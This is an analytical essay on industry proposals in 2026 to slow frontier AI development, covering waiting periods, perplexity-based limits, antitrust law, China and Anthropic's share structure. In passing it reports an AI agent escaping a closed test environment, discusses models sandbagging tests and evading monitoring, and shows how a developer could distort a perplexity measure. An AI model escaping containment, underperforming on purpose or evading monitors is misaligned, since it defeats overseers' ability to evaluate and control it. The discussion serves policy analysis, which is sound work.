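People inside the AI industry made three proposals for slowing AI development in the second half of 2026. Employees of the frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September and outlined a law in November. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits that all developers would share. They all worried that careful companies would fall behind careless ones, but they differed on how to get other companies to slow down too.

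### The July letter

As Zvi points out, the letter's signatories wanted the US government to help prepare for future coordination, not to change the pace immediately, so the letter requires nothing of developers. Willison (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories, and both later made their own proposals.

Tools for checking what rivals are doing would help most with an assurance problem. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a different problem. If the labs do face a prisoner's dilemma, tools for detecting cheats are not enough, because somebody also has to punish them.

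The signatures themselves might reassure rivals slightly. In Papenhausen's model with a 20% chance of disaster, a player that builds gets −1.00 if its rival pauses and −1.80 if its rival builds. A company that intends to race therefore still gains by persuading others to stop, so it would have a reason to sign a letter in favour of pacing. But most of the signatories were employees, who have less reason than a company to mislead its competitors.

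### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei proposed three steps in September. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The November plan develops the second step into an outline for legislation. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block training that was too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

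The wait is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement. For example, suppose every model takes the same amount of research to build, the first takes 120 days, and each new model doubles the speed of research. During a wait, the company continues its research with the best model that has already completed its wait. The table shows the day the company finishes each model.

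| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 180 | 187 | 210 | 225 |
| 3 | 210 | 224 | 270 | 285 |
| 4 | 225 | 246 | 300 | 330 |
| 5 | 233 | 261 | 330 | 360 |

Without a wait, the fifth model arrives about a week after the fourth, and no evaluator could study the fourth before the company used it to build the fifth. A 60-day wait delays the fifth model by about 97 days and guarantees evaluators two months with each model before the company uses it in research. The wait therefore addresses the problem that safety checks take a fixed time while development speeds up. Two months may still be too short, since METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on about 11 weeks of access to company data.

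Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait. In the example, a wait of that length delays the fifth model by only 28 days.

As a law, the plan would also weaken a prisoner's dilemma between American companies, because large enough penalties would keep a company from gaining by skipping the wait. The embedded evaluators could detect violations that outsiders would otherwise miss. They could also observe unreleased models, and Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden progress is a reason to have them do so.

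The rule needs a definition of a "much stronger" model. If regulators compared each model with the one before it, a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in several small steps. Regulators would have to compare each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

### OpenAI's shared limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They also write that competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power, so they would keep the rivalry between companies but restrict how far it can go.

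Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text it was not trained on. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. Lower is better, and researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, instead.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own scores, although he acknowledged that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Publishing the scores gives up a competitive advantage, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to cooperate than a signature is. Publication could also intensify a contest for first place, as public knowledge of capabilities does in Armstrong's model.

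Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Without a penalty, the limits could work in a stag hunt but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

Shared limits could still reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution. In August, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to the computing power it needed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If only OpenAI does this monitoring, it may lose its place to a rival that uses the same computing power for research. If every developer had to take on the same overhead to show adequate safeguards, their ranking would hardly change, much as a helmet rule leaves every hockey player's chances the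 same.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that loss reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code, and receives rewards for doing well. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's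 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Pachocki had anticipated this objection. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that he named himself:

- Scores are hard to compare between companies.
- They are not tied to tests that a developer can act on.
- They leave out advances made after pretraining.
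- Nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

He had also proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so Kaplan's first point counts against using perplexity alone.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Using 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he finds that capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. So about half of the progress would have continued under a fixed limit, with a range from 35% to 75%. The estimate may not apply to closed models. The true share could also be higher, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

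Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer can make a model's loss look worse while barely reducing the model's ability. Suppose an agreement forbids models with a perplexity below 10, and Alder has one that scores 8. Alder trains it to assign a fifth of its probability to a meaningless symbol that never occurs in real text. Every real word then gets four fifths of its former probability, and the model's perplexity rises to 8 / 0.8, or 10. If Alder's software ignores the symbol, the model writes as well as before.

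Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to every word containing a Z, but it could be arbitrarily capable. An inspector who saw the model's probabilities would easily catch this trick. But Alder would choose which change to make, and a less obvious one could be much harder to find.

This is the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law, except that the developer wants a bad score. When perplexity was only a research tool, a developer that distorted its figure would mostly have misled itself. Once the limit uses that figure to determine who may continue, a developer that fears its rivals has a reason to distort it and to suspect that they are doing the same. That suspicion could undo the trust the limit was supposed to create.

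The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways people did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models practise tasks, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. The limit would shift developers' effort to work it does not measure, much as Alder's bonus for benchmark scores led its engineer to neglect safety work. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use the time below the limit to find better ways to train models, then make a sudden jump when the limit loosened.

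Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, and the limit could soon constrain his company. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve he published includes three unreleased models, and the latest, from November, has a much lower loss than the earlier ones. But Ivanov's estimate independently supports Kaplan's first objection, and anyone can check the arithmetic behind the second.

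These faults do not make perplexity worse than the alternatives. Larsen and colleagues think a simple limit, under which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months, would be good but not as good as other ways of pacing. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers a perplexity limit to a limit on computing power, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer, so a limit at that level would not have affected them.

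Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A trick that distorts loss would not necessarily affect these. However, a model that deliberately did badly on tests could look weak on the first two at once. The third is harder for a model to fake if evaluators can see the company's research records.

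### Gaps in the proposals

| | July letter | Amodei's plan | OpenAI's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New companies and open-weight developers** | Depends on the tools that governments develop | A US law could bind new American companies, but could not easily control people who have already downloaded a model | Bind only developers that agree to them |
| **Other countries** | Asks for an international effort | Separate talks with China, backed by export controls | Foreign developers could join, but nothing makes them |
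| **Value of being first** | Unchanged | Unchanged, although a lead grows more slowly | Unchanged, but followers can catch up at each limit |
| **The measure** | Still to be developed | Regulators must decide which models are much stronger | Developers can distort perplexity |

None of the three proposals would make second place worth more. If the leaders stopped at a limit and the best open-weight model kept improving at the same pace, it would catch up in about three months, judging by Raschka's figures. The leaders would then have little advantage in raw capability, and would probably compete harder on products, reinforcement learning and whatever else the limit didn't cover.

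### Do the plans protect incumbents?

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies have bent regulation to serve themselves. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, likewise complains that Amodei wants the government to impose his own rules on all frontier companies, and notes the unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

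A company in a prisoner's dilemma that wants mutual restraint has to ask for a rule that binds its competitors. A company that wants protection from competition would ask for the same thing, so the request alone is weak evidence of its motives. The effects of the rules are better evidence. The plan's audits favour large companies. If they cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.2% of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and 20% from one that earns $100 million. But the waiting period most disadvantages whoever has the strongest model, and OpenAI's limits would stop the leaders while their followers caught up.

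A remedy for selection makes this harder to judge, because it has to prevent careless newcomers from outgrowing careful companies, which would also please incumbents. Lawmakers could reduce the protection for incumbents by applying the rules only to models above a certain capability, whoever built them, and by paying the evaluators with public funds. A small company would then face the full rules only when it reached the frontier.

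Another of Anthropic's requests is more open to Sacks's objection. Willison quotes a statement in which the company denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models but called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations". Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Stopping it might keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it would not restrain Anthropic and would make it harder for competitors to catch up with the company.

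### Would competition law forbid an agreement?

The US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions alone do not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

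The objection applies mainly to OpenAI's proposal, which asks developers to agree among themselves. A law such as the one Amodei wants is not a private agreement, and US courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even if it would reduce competition. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as something labs could adopt "individually", which is safer than a contract. But a court might infer an agreement if each company publicly promises to stop on condition that the others do. Congress could settle the question with an exemption for safety limits.

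The reason for the law would still apply under an exemption, because a joint slowdown would delay some of the benefits customers get from the race. An agreement on minimum safety checks is easier to defend than one that limits how good a product may be, because customers benefit from the checks.

### Would China join?

The worry is that Chinese companies would carry on and overtake American ones that had slowed down. In the waiting-period example, suppose a follower 93 days behind, which is Raschka's figure for the best Chinese open-weight model, does the same research without waiting. If the leader has a 60-day wait, it finishes its fourth model on day 300 and the follower finishes its fourth on day 318. But the follower finishes its fifth on day 326, four days before the leader. With a 90-day wait, the follower gets ahead at the fourth model. With a 14-day wait, it is still 65 days behind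 at the fifth.

In practice, the follower might have fewer chips and less capable AI to help with its research, and export controls are meant to keep it that way. Amodei's plan therefore relies on the United States having a large enough lead to slow down and still stay ahead. This could work for a few generations of models, but it does not get China to agree to slow down. It may even make agreement harder, because a Chinese official who reads Amodei's statement that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" has little reason to expect the United States to stop if China does.

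Inspections could persuade China to join an agreement only if its government already thought disaster likely enough to make mutual restraint worthwhile. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Reports of serious accidents could bring the two governments' estimates of the risk closer together, though the hotline itself wouldn't limit anyone.

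### Is there a dilemma to solve?

Landymore mocks Altman for worrying about the speed of AI: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The serious objection is that nothing forces companies like Altman's to race, so they could stop without a treaty or a law.

Both companies have recently slowed down on their own. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. Amodei said Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Delaying pretraining sacrifices more than delaying a release, because it holds up the next generation of the technology as well as the income from it.

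These pauses show that competition leaves the companies some freedom to stop, but they are too short to show that either could withstand a year-long pause. OpenAI's "competitive cost" doesn't prove that it faces a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that pauses alone is also worse off in a stag hunt.

The objection is strongest if the companies prefer the race. In that deadlock, shared limits would fail because nobody wanted them, and talk of a trap would be an excuse. Amodei wants a slower pace for everyone, though he thinks stopping AI development altogether would be undesirable because of its benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would develop it first. These positions are consistent, since a company can prefer joint pacing to racing and still prefer racing to a full stop. As with autonomous weapons, a concrete offer of limits that inspectors could enforce would help to show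 who prefers the race.

### Anthropic's voting shares

A company that wants to hold back may also have to resist its own investors. Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, with a structure that gives public shareholders almost no control. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes how it works. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote.

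Investors who disliked a six-week delay could therefore sell their shares but not vote to end it. This makes the company's promises more believable to rivals, who would otherwise wonder whether shareholders might replace the board after one bad quarter. In a stag hunt, that confidence could help persuade rivals to hold back too.

The structure can't make investors buy shares. Suppose Anthropic needs $20 billion for new data centres. If the market values the company at $1 trillion, it has to sell about 2% of itself, but if its caution halves the price, it has to sell about 4%. The founders keep their vote in both cases, but existing owners and employees who are paid in shares lose more at the lower price. If the price falls far enough, the company has to build less. The structure also can't win back customers who leave.

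The structure also doesn't stop careless companies from growing faster. If AI takes over AI research, this could matter within a year rather than over decades. A company that delays each model by 60 days could lose its lead, as in the example with China, even if its founders kept all their votes.

The shield protects the people behind it whatever they decide, so founders who wanted to be first would also be safe from cautious shareholders. The trust could resist those founders through the board. Its power has no end date, but the company can amend the arrangement. The founders' control ends once their holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.
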